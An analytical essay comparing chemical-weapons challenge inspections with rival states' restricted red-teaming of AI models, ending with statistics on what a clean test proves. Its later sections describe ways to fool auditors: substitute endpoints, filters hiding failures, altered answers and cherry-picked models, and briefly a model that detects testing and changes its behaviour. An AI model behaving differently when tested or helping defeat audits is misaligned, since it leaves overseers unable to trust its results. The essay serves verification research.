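The hosts had good reason to restrict the observer, because he was trying to spy on them. But the restriction gave him grounds for a public complaint unrelated to chemical weapons. The experts concluded that an observer should see enough to confirm that the inspection team was thorough. In an AI test by a rival state, every tester would be in the observer's position.

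### Five rooms out of fifteen

Erehwon also has a research laboratory that does confidential government work. The hosts let the inspectors into only 5 of the building's 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. The inspectors find five dimly lit, empty rooms with fume hoods, the ventilated cabinets in which chemists handle dangerous substances. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway and asks to see it. The hosts refuse because its number was not among the five drawn.

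The value of such a search depends on how many rooms contain evidence. If one does, the inspectors have a 5 in 15 chance of entering it, or one in three. Suppose instead that three rooms do. There are 3,003 ways to choose 5 rooms from 15, written C(15,5). To miss all three guilty rooms, the inspectors must choose all five from the other 12, which they can do in C(12,5), or 792, ways. Their chance of entering at least one guilty room is therefore

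1 − C(12,5)/C(15,5) = 1 − 792/3,003 ≈ 0.74,

or about 74%. The same sum for the British building with 40 zones gives inspectors who enter 8 of them a roughly even chance of finding one of three guilty zones. Random selection is reasonably good at exposing a violation spread over several rooms and poor at exposing a small one.

Even these figures overstate the inspectors' chances. They hold only if an inspector who enters a room involved in a violation recognises it, and if the host cannot move anything after the draw. The British hosts dealt with the second problem by checking people at the bunker doors. The first is harder, because a room with a fume hood and no chemicals could be an unused laboratory or one that somebody cleared last week.

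Several experts said the inspectors should have been allowed to walk through the whole building with the doors open before picking five rooms to examine closely. Suppose the walk showed that seven of the 15 rooms were ordinary offices and that the one room with evidence of a violation was among the other eight. The inspectors' chance of picking it would rise from 5 in 15 to 5 in 8, or about 63%. They could also choose the high-security area if they thought it was the obvious place to look.

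A host that expects inspectors to choose rooms by appearance can disguise the room that holds evidence of a violation as an office. The inspectors might then rule it out at once and do worse than if they had chosen at random. They could protect themselves by choosing most of the rooms by appearance and one or two at random.

The workshop summary recommends random selection mainly for places that look the same from outside and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. It also accepts the method for nuclear weapons plants, where a full tour would reveal too much about how the weapons are made. In a mixed laboratory, random selection prevents inspectors from using what they have noticed to decide where to look.

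Red-teamers depend even more on what they notice, because they work by varying inputs that produce strange answers. If the host insisted on drawing inputs at random from an agreed list, testers could estimate how often the model fails on that list, but they could not follow up on a strange answer.

### Norway plays a nuclear power

The best-documented exercise in managed access concerned nuclear weapons. In June 2009, Norwegian and British officials rehearsed how one state might watch another dismantle a warhead without learning how to build one. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported the results to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

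The two countries swapped roles to reduce the risk that the British would reveal real secrets. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played Torland, a nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state. Torland had declared it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to watch it take one apart. The exercise took place at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of the bomb's plutonium.

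Torland, the host, imposed severe restrictions. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches, changed (in principle) into clothes that the host supplied, and walked past a metal detector. They wrote with the host's pens in numbered notepads, and the host read their notes before releasing them. Guards escorted them around marked exclusion zones and shrouded equipment. Torland supplied the instruments for the secure area, and its own staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched.

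The inspectors relied mainly on tracking the bomb through its dismantling. Before sealing the rooms, they checked them for hidden radioactive material. At agreed stages, Torland presented the radioactive part in a closed container, and a detector that showed only a green or red light confirmed that the expected material was inside. The inspectors put glue mixed with glitter on every seal, which gave each one a random pattern that the host could not easily copy. They photographed the patterns and later compared the pictures on their own computers, outside the secure area.

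The inspectors reported high confidence that nobody had swapped the object Torland called an Odin bomb at any point in the process, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. But none of the measurements could show that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, which the two governments call the initialisation problem. Torland had provided documents on the bomb's history and let a few inspectors see its casing, but the governments considered such documents of limited value unless measurements supported them.

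AI testers face the same difficulty with a curated endpoint. They might establish that they had attacked the same model, unchanged, throughout and still not know whether it was the one the host uses. A seal, or its electronic equivalent, is useful only after someone has identified the item it protects.

The restrictions also left gaps. Torland had shrouded some tools that its workers needed for the dismantling, so the inspectors couldn't seal them. A shroud could have hidden a shielded container for carrying material away. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles proved almost impossible to seal. The host also had too few people to act as both escorts and technicians, and at times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

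After the exercise, the participants identified several points where Torland could have diverted material or deceived the inspectors. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because it could not have predicted those opportunities. A state that had spent years preparing to cheat might have created better ones. Both teams were nevertheless highly confident that they had met their obligations, though the two governments acknowledged that they could not measure confidence. The teams had also become friendlier during the week, which may have affected their confidence.

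### Small teams and honest hosts

By 2002 at least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections, among them Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Tucker notes that they all used teams of about ten, whereas the workshop's scenario needed 30 inspectors. According to the workshop summary, inspectors would spend eight hours of each day inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting. A team of 30 would therefore have about ten people inspecting at any moment, some of whom would have to watch the gates, while a team of ten would have about three.

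Even with a full team and no limit set by the host, inspectors would have time for only a few samples. The OPCW estimated that they could collect and analyse no more than five to seven during a challenge inspection, because each one takes so long to prepare and test.

Some trials revealed practical weaknesses that hosts could exploit. In a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at the change of shift. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the team spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

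The OPCW has since rehearsed the procedure more completely. In Thakur and Haru's book, the Australian defence scientist Robert Mathews mentions an exercise that ran from the first request, through a special session of the Executive Council, to the final report. He also recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four real requests a year. If those inspections had taken place, they would have shown which lessons from the rehearsals were wrong.

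No host in these accounts was trying to hide a violation, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. An honest host may have reasons to restrict inspectors, as the British nuclear sites did, but it does not spend its five days of preparation emptying a laboratory, coaching witnesses or choosing which drums to give up. The exercises can therefore show that a restriction protects a secret, annoys inspectors or takes too long, but not how often it would cause inspectors to miss a real violation.

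An exercise could measure how host restrictions affect the evidence if the organisers hid a harmless stand-in for nerve agent at only some sites and rewarded the hosts for concealing it. They would have to repeat the inspection many times, with and without each restriction, which would be very expensive at a chemical plant. A similar exercise with AI would be much cheaper, because a developer can train a known flaw into a model, copy the model and give each group of testers a different level of access.

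## What real inspections show about restricted access

Unlike the rehearsals, real inspections have sometimes faced a government that was hiding weapons. But none was a challenge inspection, which no state appears to have requested by late November 2026, more than 29 years after the CWC came into force. There is therefore no record of how managed access in its strongest form works in practice.

The evidence comes from chemical sampling, UN inspections in Iraq, British and American visits to Soviet laboratories, and OPCW inspections in Syria. These cases show how hosts use restrictions and what inspectors can learn despite them, but not whether a powerful state would open a secret military site within five days at a rival's request. Iraq accepted inspections after losing a war, and Syria joined the treaty under threat of American air strikes.

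### Why no state has asked

In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, but it never asked for an inspection. Tucker suggests that the United States may have wanted to protect its intelligence on Iran. A request can be vague, but inspectors need precise information to know where to look, and whatever the Executive Council discusses is likely to leak. Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at its Guantanamo Bay base and didn't ask for an inspection either.

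A state that requests an inspection also risks a retaliatory inspection of its own sites. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) suggests that several states could make the request together so that no single one becomes the target.

China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every other form of consultation before it requests an inspection. The European Union replied that the negotiators had softened the draft from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible", which makes consultation optional. Many countries would take a request without prior consultation as an insult, but consultation would warn a guilty host, which could then remove the evidence.

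Another fear is that an inspection will find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former US official, said that if the OPCW went into Syria and found no evidence, Russia would use this to discredit the organisation. She meant investigations of chemical attacks, but the risk seems greater in a challenge inspection, where the host can restrict the search and then publicise the result.

The long gap without challenge inspections has become an obstacle to requesting one. The experts at the 2002 workshop wanted one or two a year, but they recognised that after five years without any, a request would no longer look like a normal part of the treaty.

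Governments have put pressure on Sudan without requesting a challenge inspection. The United States concluded in 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it demanded immediate, unrestricted access for inspectors. By November some OPCW members had taken the milder step of asking Sudan for clarification. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, complained that nobody had given her staff detailed information. Yet American newspapers had already described photographs, videos and messages about the army's weapons programme.

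Sudan has offered its own evidence instead. *OIAC* (2026), from the state news agency SUNA, describes a health ministry report that found no contamination, no unusual deaths and normal radiation levels. Radiation levels are not evidence of whether a chemical attack took place, and the ministry is part of the government under suspicion. Sudan also says it proposed a field investigation by experts and that the United States, its accuser, never replied. If so, the United States passed up a chance to collect better evidence.

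### From a sample to a result

By July 2014, the OPCW had carried out 68 sampling missions at Schedule 2 plants, according to *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg, 2014), a presentation by the head of the OPCW's laboratory. Plant staff take the samples during these routine visits, following the plant's safety rules, whereas inspectors would take them in a challenge inspection.

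A typical sample is 250 millilitres of water, 250 grams of soil, or a cloth wiped around the inside of a reactor. The team splits it into eight portions. According to an OPCW leaflet, one goes to the host, two are for analysis on site, and five are kept in reserve for outside laboratories. If the two sides dispute the result, they can test the same material again.

The chemists usually have to extract the chemicals from the soil or water with a solvent. They then inject about a thousandth of a millilitre of the extract into a gas chromatograph, where compounds travel through a long, thin tube at different speeds and come out one after another. A mass spectrometer breaks up each compound's molecules and measures the masses of the fragments, which form a pattern that chemists can use to identify the compound.

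Software compares each pattern with the OPCW's database, which held about 5,000 compounds in 2014. It can distinguish even closely related chemicals. In Gregg's example, two similar nerve agents have identical largest fragments, but the software matches each to the right entry with a score of 97 out of 100. The method easily identifies a chemical at one part per million, or about four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel of water.

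If an inspection team wants confirmation, it sends portions of its samples to at least two independent laboratories. After the sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, a UN team collected samples between 26 and 29 August and did no chemical analysis in Syria. Four laboratories had reported back by 10 September, and on 13 September the UN team reported that the attackers had used sarin.

A challenge inspection allows much less time. Tucker advises taking samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, so that the results arrive before the team leaves. In an 84-hour inspection, this leaves the first 36 hours for sampling, and the laboratory equipment takes four to six hours to set up. A host that keeps inspectors out of a building for those 36 hours may therefore prevent them from getting a result on site, even if it then lets them in.

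### Blinding and its five levels

The blinding software that protects a company's secret ingredients searches only for compounds in the OPCW's database. It has five levels, each withholding more than the last, and the inspectors negotiate the level with the host.

At the fifth level, the analyst sees only a yes or no answer to whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical. Tucker explains that a yes does not identify the chemical or show whether the match is exact or partial. The analyst also can't tell whether the machine is working properly. A no could mean that the sample is clean, that the machine has failed, or that the sample contains a new agent missing from the database, since the software does not report unlisted compounds.

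Inspectors cannot easily change the level on the same machine once they have started, so they may need a second machine if a result looks odd. The OPCW also has portable instruments that are quicker to use, but Gregg notes that several have no restricted mode. A host that insists on blinding could therefore object to those as well.

Blinding is the closest precedent in chemical weapons inspections for filtering an AI's output. If a filter reported only whether an answer contained forbidden content, AI testers would have the same doubt as chemical inspectors, because a negative result could also mean that the filter had missed a nerve-agent recipe or stopped working.

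The chemists have an advantage over AI testers because they run their own instrument. Even when it is blinded, they could test it with a sample they know contains a listed chemical. AI testers could try something similar by getting the model to repeat an agreed passage that the filter should report. But the filter would run on the host's computers, and the host could make it recognise that passage while missing others.

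A transcript also has no good equivalent of the reserved portions. Testers can send copies of a model's answer to eight laboratories, but none of the laboratories can use a copy to find out how the model would have answered a slightly different question. For that, they would need continued access to the same model.

Tucker proposes carrying out the analysis in front of the host's representatives as a less damaging alternative to blinding. The representatives could see that the inspectors were not misusing the equipment, but the inspectors would still see the company's secret ingredients. A host would have less reason to accept this from a rival government's testers than from OPCW staff.

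### American limits on warrants and samples

The United States has also restricted inspections through its own law. Officials need a separate criminal warrant for each American site owner who refuses entry, and it must specify where the inspectors want to go and why. According to Tucker, most other countries that have passed laws to carry out the treaty do not require a magistrate's warrant.

American courts normally require probable cause for a criminal warrant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accusing state needs only a concern and can keep its intelligence secret. A judge could therefore lack the evidence to issue a warrant for inspectors whom the treaty entitles to enter. However, the treaty allows for a host's constitutional rules on searches.

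The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives a challenged state no right of refusal. The United States also forbids sending samples collected on its territory to laboratories abroad. Critics, including the American chemical weapons specialist Amy Smithson, argued that such exemptions weakened the treaty and encouraged other states to claim their own. Supporters in the Senate wanted to protect companies' trade secrets.

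Supporters of a ban on exporting samples have a reasonable concern. Blinding protects a sample only while a restricted machine is analysing it, and a foreign laboratory with its own portion could test for anything. But when inspectors suspect an unlisted agent, an outside laboratory is their main way to test for it despite the blinding, so the ban makes blinding more harmful.

The United States could offer laboratories at home, since two of the OPCW's 21 designated laboratories were American in 2014, but a rival might not trust them. Only four of the 17 countries with designated laboratories had two. If every state had required its samples to be analyzed at home, as the United States does, most could not have provided the two independent analyses that the OPCW wants. An AI host could create a similar difficulty by letting testers read full transcripts only inside its own borders, where they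 could not consult most of their colleagues.

### Iraq's sensitive sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the right to inspect any site, but Iraq repeatedly blocked inspectors from places that it said concerned national security. In June 1996 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, agreed a compromise with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. When Iraq called a site sensitive, the inspectors would surround it and wait for a senior Iraqi official to arrive. A small group, initially limited to four people, would then go in.

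Delays in admitting inspectors gave the Iraqis time to remove evidence. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a sensitive site filmed guards moving files and burning documents. The next year, after months of confrontation, Iraq admitted inspectors to eight presidential sites, accompanied by diplomats. The inspectors found no weapons, and many of the buildings contained no documents or computers.

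Many governments took this behaviour as a sign that Iraq still had chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. Iraq had other reasons to keep inspectors away. Saddam Hussein feared for his own safety, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on his government.

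Iraq deceived the inspectors about its past biological weapons programme, and UNSCOM exposed this largely with evidence from outside the country. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. Sales records could help a rival discover that a state had bought enough chips to train a large AI model, but they would not show how the model fails.

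### Rival experts in Soviet laboratories

In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Soviet biological facilities. They worked directly for rival governments, as testers in a bilateral AI agreement would. They knew what to look for because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the facilities, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described a secret weapons programme.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described how the hosts restricted the visitors. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, citing quarantine rules. They also resisted close examination of a chamber for testing explosive devices. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that some milling machines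 were for grinding salt.

The visitors still concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. The hosts could keep them out of rooms but couldn't explain why institutes that claimed to do peaceful research needed equipment for spreading germs with explosives. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet programme.

These visits are the best evidence that a rival's experts can learn the truth despite severe restrictions. But the experts had an insider's account to check, and we can't tell from the visits how they would have done without it. They could also look at large machines and talk to nervous scientists. Testers at an AI endpoint have fewer chances to catch the host in a contradiction because they see no machines and meet no staff.

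Soviet experts made a return visit to American sites in December 1991, among them Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States. He wrote that the visit convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme. An inspection that finds nothing can therefore persuade a rival's expert, at least one who knows from his own work what a weapons programme needs. Few AI testers could know as much about a model's unknown failures.

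### Barzah and the sites Syria never declared

Syria declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the CWC in 2013, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. One inspector said that everything his team knew about was gone, but Greengarden points out that the team had relied on Syria to tell it what weapons it had. In April 2018, the OPCW still could not confirm that the declaration was accurate.

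The inspections of a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, show how restrictions can affect inspectors' work at a known site. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with access to every building and room. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would come on 29 January. Syria asked for a delay, citing security concerns, and did not let them visit until 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. The inspectors did not inspect every area and did not explain why in their report.

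The inspectors returned in November. Neither inspection found listed chemicals or any activity that broke the treaty. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France still believed Barzah was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, so they bombed it.

Greengarden thinks it highly likely that Barzah held an unlisted chemical such as chlorine, which Syria had used as a weapon. He gives no direct evidence, and chlorine is also used to make medicines. But he is right that Syria had time to move any such chemical and that a search for listed chemicals might have missed it. The inspections therefore did little to settle whether the centre was involved in chemical weapons work.

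He argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He says an observer could then have watched the inspectors, and the rules on logging vehicles would have stopped Syria from moving weapons undetected. The last claim is too strong, because private cars are exempt from searches and Tucker reports that the OPCW thinks the host's own log has no credibility.

Even full access to Barzah would not have revealed weapons at an undeclared site elsewhere. Syria had declared 26 sites, but after Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW received information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. A year later, the new government said that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites with unrestricted access. Syria may have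 been required to declare at least two of the locations they visited in 2025.

Chemical weapons experts from Assad's government helped the search in August 2025 by sharing information about a location with undeclared items, but poor security delayed a visit until the following year (OPCW, 2026). The new government has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security Newswire. In August 2026, three months after inspectors confirmed the discovery of Assad's hidden munitions, Syria destroyed 42 munitions (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

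Barzah and the hidden munitions call for different remedies. At Barzah, inspectors needed to get in sooner, enter every room and search for more chemicals. To find the munitions, they needed to know where to look, and much of that information came only after the government that hid them fell. Similarly, removing every filter and rate limit from one AI model would not help testers find another that the host had kept secret.

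### An inspectorate short of money

Inspectors also lose access when they can't afford to travel. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution, according to Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The organisation had already used up an €8 million reserve, and Dallafior told staff that she would pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria.

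By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons. The unpaid €13.6 million would cover about two-thirds of the shortfall. Koblentz warned that the lack of money would also prevent new investigations in Sudan, where the United States was demanding immediate inspections, and into Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine.

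The OPCW is supposed to be ready for a challenge inspection at any time, and its Director-General reported on its preparations in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). But in 2002, when Tucker's workshop met, the OPCW's budget had no separate funds for one, so the money would have had to come from routine inspections. An AI testing body that depended for money on the states it tested would be exposed to the same budget pressure, since a host that disliked its findings could stop paying.

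## What statistics say a restricted test can prove

A null result means less when the host has restricted the test, and simple arithmetic can show how much less. Suppose a host gives a rival's testers 84 hours, the length of a challenge inspection, with one of its models. They try to make it produce working instructions for a nerve agent and never succeed. How much this should reassure them depends on how many queries the host allowed, what its filter removed and which model they were actually querying.

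### Rate limits

Suppose the model fails on a share p of the testers' queries. A single query then passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have given them a clean run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

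p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the host allows 1,000 queries an hour, the testers can send 84,000 in 84 hours. If they find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0036%. At 10 queries an hour, they can send only 840, and that upper limit rises to 0.36%.

Even at the lower bound, the model could fail once in every 28,000 queries. An attacker who sent a query every three seconds would send that many within a day. The bound also covers only queries like the ones the testers sent. Testers who worked only in English would learn nothing about the model's failures in Korean.

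*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how far a test with no failures should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates, such as one that is half the other. If testers are comparing 0.01% with 0.005%, a clean run of 84,000 queries is about 67 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. A clean run of 840 queries is only 1.04 times as likely at the lower rate, which is hardly any evidence.

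By Kaur's calculation, 458 prompts are enough to produce a tenfold shift if the higher rate is 1%. But even 100,000 prompts cannot produce a twofold shift if that rate is below about 0.0014%, and rare, catastrophic failures may occur at rates that low. Testers under a rate limit can partly compensate by scoring more strictly, for instance by counting an answer that gives half the steps as a failure. Such answers are more common than complete instructions, so a run with none of them is stronger evidence.

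### Filters

If a filter hides a share f of failures, testers see a failure on only p(1 − f) of their queries. The rule of three applies to what they can see, so the bound on the unfiltered model becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − f)).

Epidemiologists make the same correction when a medical test misses some infections. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates the expected number of true positives by multiplying the sample size by the prevalence and by the test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects. If a filter hides 99% of failures, red-teaming has a sensitivity of 1%.

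| Queries in 84 hours | Bound with no filter | Bound if the filter hides 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 84,000 (1,000 an hour) | 0.0036% | 0.36% |
| 840 (10 an hour) | 0.36% | 36% |

*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the plan for a study of coronavirus infections in England, applied this correction to a test assumed to detect 65% of infections. If 476 people in an area all tested negative, the researchers could exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above gives 1.0%. Replacing the 3 with 3.7, the value for a two-sided 95% interval, gives about 1.2%.

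Epidemiologists can measure a test's sensitivity by trying it on people they know to be infected. AI testers could measure f the same way only if they had some of the unfiltered model's failures to send through the filter. Without any information about f, they have no bound. If the filter hides more than about 99.64% of failures, even a model that failed all 840 queries would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

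The host could strengthen the evidence by marking each response it blocks. Suppose it blocks 84 of the 840 responses and lets the testers read 30 of these, chosen at random, as an AI version of paragraph 49 might require. They find no failures. If seven of the 84 had been failures, a random 30 would have missed them all only 4% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that there were no more than six, or 0.7% of the 840 responses. The upper bound on the model's failure rate would be somewhat higher, since another 840 queries might produce more failures.

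If the two states only want to judge a public service, and the same filter runs for every customer, the filtered system is the right thing to measure and the plain 3/n bound applies. They need the correction if they are worried about someone who can run the model without the filter, such as a thief who copies the weights.

### Curated endpoints

More queries cannot fully make up for doubt about which model is behind the endpoint. Let q be the highest probability that an unsafe model would reveal itself through the endpoint the host supplies. A host with an unsafe model then produces a null result with a probability of at least 1 − q. A host with a safe model produces one with a probability of at most 1. A null result therefore favours "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of at most

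1/(1 − q).

Suppose the testers believe that a host with an unsafe model would have an 80% chance of connecting them to it for the whole test, and a 20% chance of connecting them to a harmless substitute instead. A clean run can then favour "safe" by a factor of at most 1/0.2, or 5. If the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of queries, a clean run of 840 queries favours "safe" by a factor of about 1.8. A clean run of 84,000 raises the factor to almost exactly 5, and a billion queries would not raise it above 5.

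The effect of a factor of 5 depends on what people believed before the test. A neutral government that thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now think it 83% likely to be safe. A rival that had given it only a 10% chance of being safe would raise this to 36%, and would still think it was probably unsafe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns of the same problem with self-driving cars, where conclusions from tests with few or no failures depend heavily on earlier assumptions.

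An honest host can face a similar cap if its model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Everything the testers see then depends on that one change, and Kaur argues that combining several kinds of test cannot get around it.

A host can also choose a favourable model instead of editing one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, in which a developer edits the model's parameters, from soft manipulation, in which it searches several models and presents the one most favourable to it. Auditors who can only send queries will miss both. Access to the code and training data exposes hard manipulation, but a developer can still hide a search by documenting only the model it chose.

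Suppose a host trains ten unsafe versions, each with a 30% chance of passing a restricted test, and tries the test on all of them in private. If the versions pass or fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes. The host can then submit a version that passed, so the official null result is almost no evidence of safety. To prevent this, the host would have to register in advance how it will choose a version and let auditors check the code and data against that method.

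### Altered answers

A host can also connect the right model and change some of its answers. Most of the theory on this concerns fairness audits, which check whether a program treats two groups of people alike. Suppose a regulator sends a bank's program 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point over the legal limit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the bank can hide the excess by changing two answers.

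Auditors can try to catch this by including applications for which they already know the program's true answer. But with five such checks, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, they would detect the two changes only 2% of the time, or 18% of the time with 50 checks.

A company can cheat in this way without changing the program. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in Meta's public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisements systematically.

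Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a large agreed set of questions and that the auditor use cryptography to read a random part of the answers without revealing which part. The company then has to make many more changes to be confident of passing. In simulations with real datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the company might be able to pass with fewer changes than the number they prove is enough.

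This defence works less well for red-teaming. A bank that changes hundreds of answers has more chances to be caught, whereas an AI host can replace every dangerous answer in the set with a refusal, which is what a safe model would have given. The testers would also have to choose all their questions in advance.

Known failures would make better checks. If testers have found a query that makes the public version of a model fail, they can repeat it at the private endpoint. A host that hides every failure has to hide this one too, and the testers will notice. The host may say it has fixed the fault, but it would then have to explain why the public version still has it.

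Testers need to keep their questions and expectations secret for as long as possible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a platform that knows which answers the auditor would find believable can always give answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor can do better with a private collection of cases whose correct answers it knows.

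The researchers tested this with programs that predict employment from census records or recognise features in photographs of celebrities. A platform could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the queries from 100 to 5,000, the amount it could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases they plotted, smile recognition. Honest programs give mostly the same answers about who is smiling, so altered answers stand out. Their answers differ more on harder tasks, so the platform can pass off its changes as ordinary errors. Open-ended questions to a language model are more like the harder tasks, since even honest models answer them in many different ways.

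A platform can also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Because the auditor could repeat its old questions, the new model has to give the same answers to them. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. If the auditor has asked about a tenth of each group, the approval gap could still shift by up to 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Their experiments used small models that make yes-or-no decisions, but large language models can also memorise a great deal, so a host could probably preserve the tested answers while changing others.

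### A failure found and a failure missed

A failure that testers find keeps most of its value as evidence under restrictions. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of queries, while a safe one cannot produce the instructions. The testers run 840 queries through a filter that hides 99% of failures. They have a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, for example from mistaking useless instructions for working ones.

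This restricted test would reveal a failure in the unsafe model about 8% of the time. Testers are about 80 times as likely to report a failure when the model is unsafe as when it is safe. They are only 1.09 times as likely to report no failure when the model is safe as when it is unsafe.

With 84,000 queries and no filter, a reported failure would favour "unsafe" by a factor of 1,000. A null result would practically prove the model safe, because an unsafe model would fail about 840 times on average. The restrictions therefore weaken the evidence from a failure but leave it strong, and make a null result almost worthless.

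Repeating the failure reduces the chance of a false alarm, which is especially important when the testers work for a rival. The host may say that the testers invented the transcript or misjudged the chemistry. This is harder to claim if the same input produces the same answer in front of both sides and a chemist from a third country. The host might also say that the failure came from a substitute model, but then it would be admitting that it deceived the testers.

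One failure shows that a system can fail, but not how often it does. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same distinction in its guidance on animal and human disease. If every sample is negative, officials can conclude with a stated level of confidence that the prevalence is below a chosen threshold, but one positive sample does not show that the prevalence is above it.

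This helps to explain Kaur's surprising finding that, in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure if the suspected failure rate is above about 0.13%. At a suspected rate of 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. But at that rate the testers would expect about five failures, so finding only one also favours the lower rate. The comparison is useful to a company checking whether it has halved a common fault. It is much less useful to a state that wants to know whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent at all, because one reproducible failure settles that question.

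### Refused access

A refusal should change a tester's belief according to how much more likely a host with something to hide is to refuse than an innocent one. Suppose testers put the chance that a host is hiding a dangerous model at 20%, and ask for the model's weights. If 90% of guilty hosts and 80% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 22%.

Now suppose they ask only how many responses the filter blocked. An innocent host loses little by answering, so perhaps 5% of innocent hosts would refuse, compared with 50% of guilty ones. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 71%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that testers learn most by requesting things an innocent host can easily provide. Governments that took Iraq's refusals as strong evidence of chemical weapons underestimated how often a state without them would refuse.

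If a refusal counts against the host, agreement has to count in its favour. In the second example, the chance that the host is guilty falls from 20% to about 12% if it provides the number. The inspectors in the British trials distrusted both resistant and over-helpful hosts, which was consistent only if they took ordinary cooperation as a sign of innocence.

A host that doesn't know its model has a failure believes the model is safe, so it refuses as often as a host whose model is safe. Its refusal therefore shouldn't change the testers' belief about whether such a failure exists, but they still lose the chance to find one.

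### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes independent queries, and red-teamers' queries rarely are. If the testers send 42 questions, each in 20 slightly different wordings, and all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, they have effectively run 42 tests. The bound is then about 7%, not the 0.36% that 840 independent queries would give.

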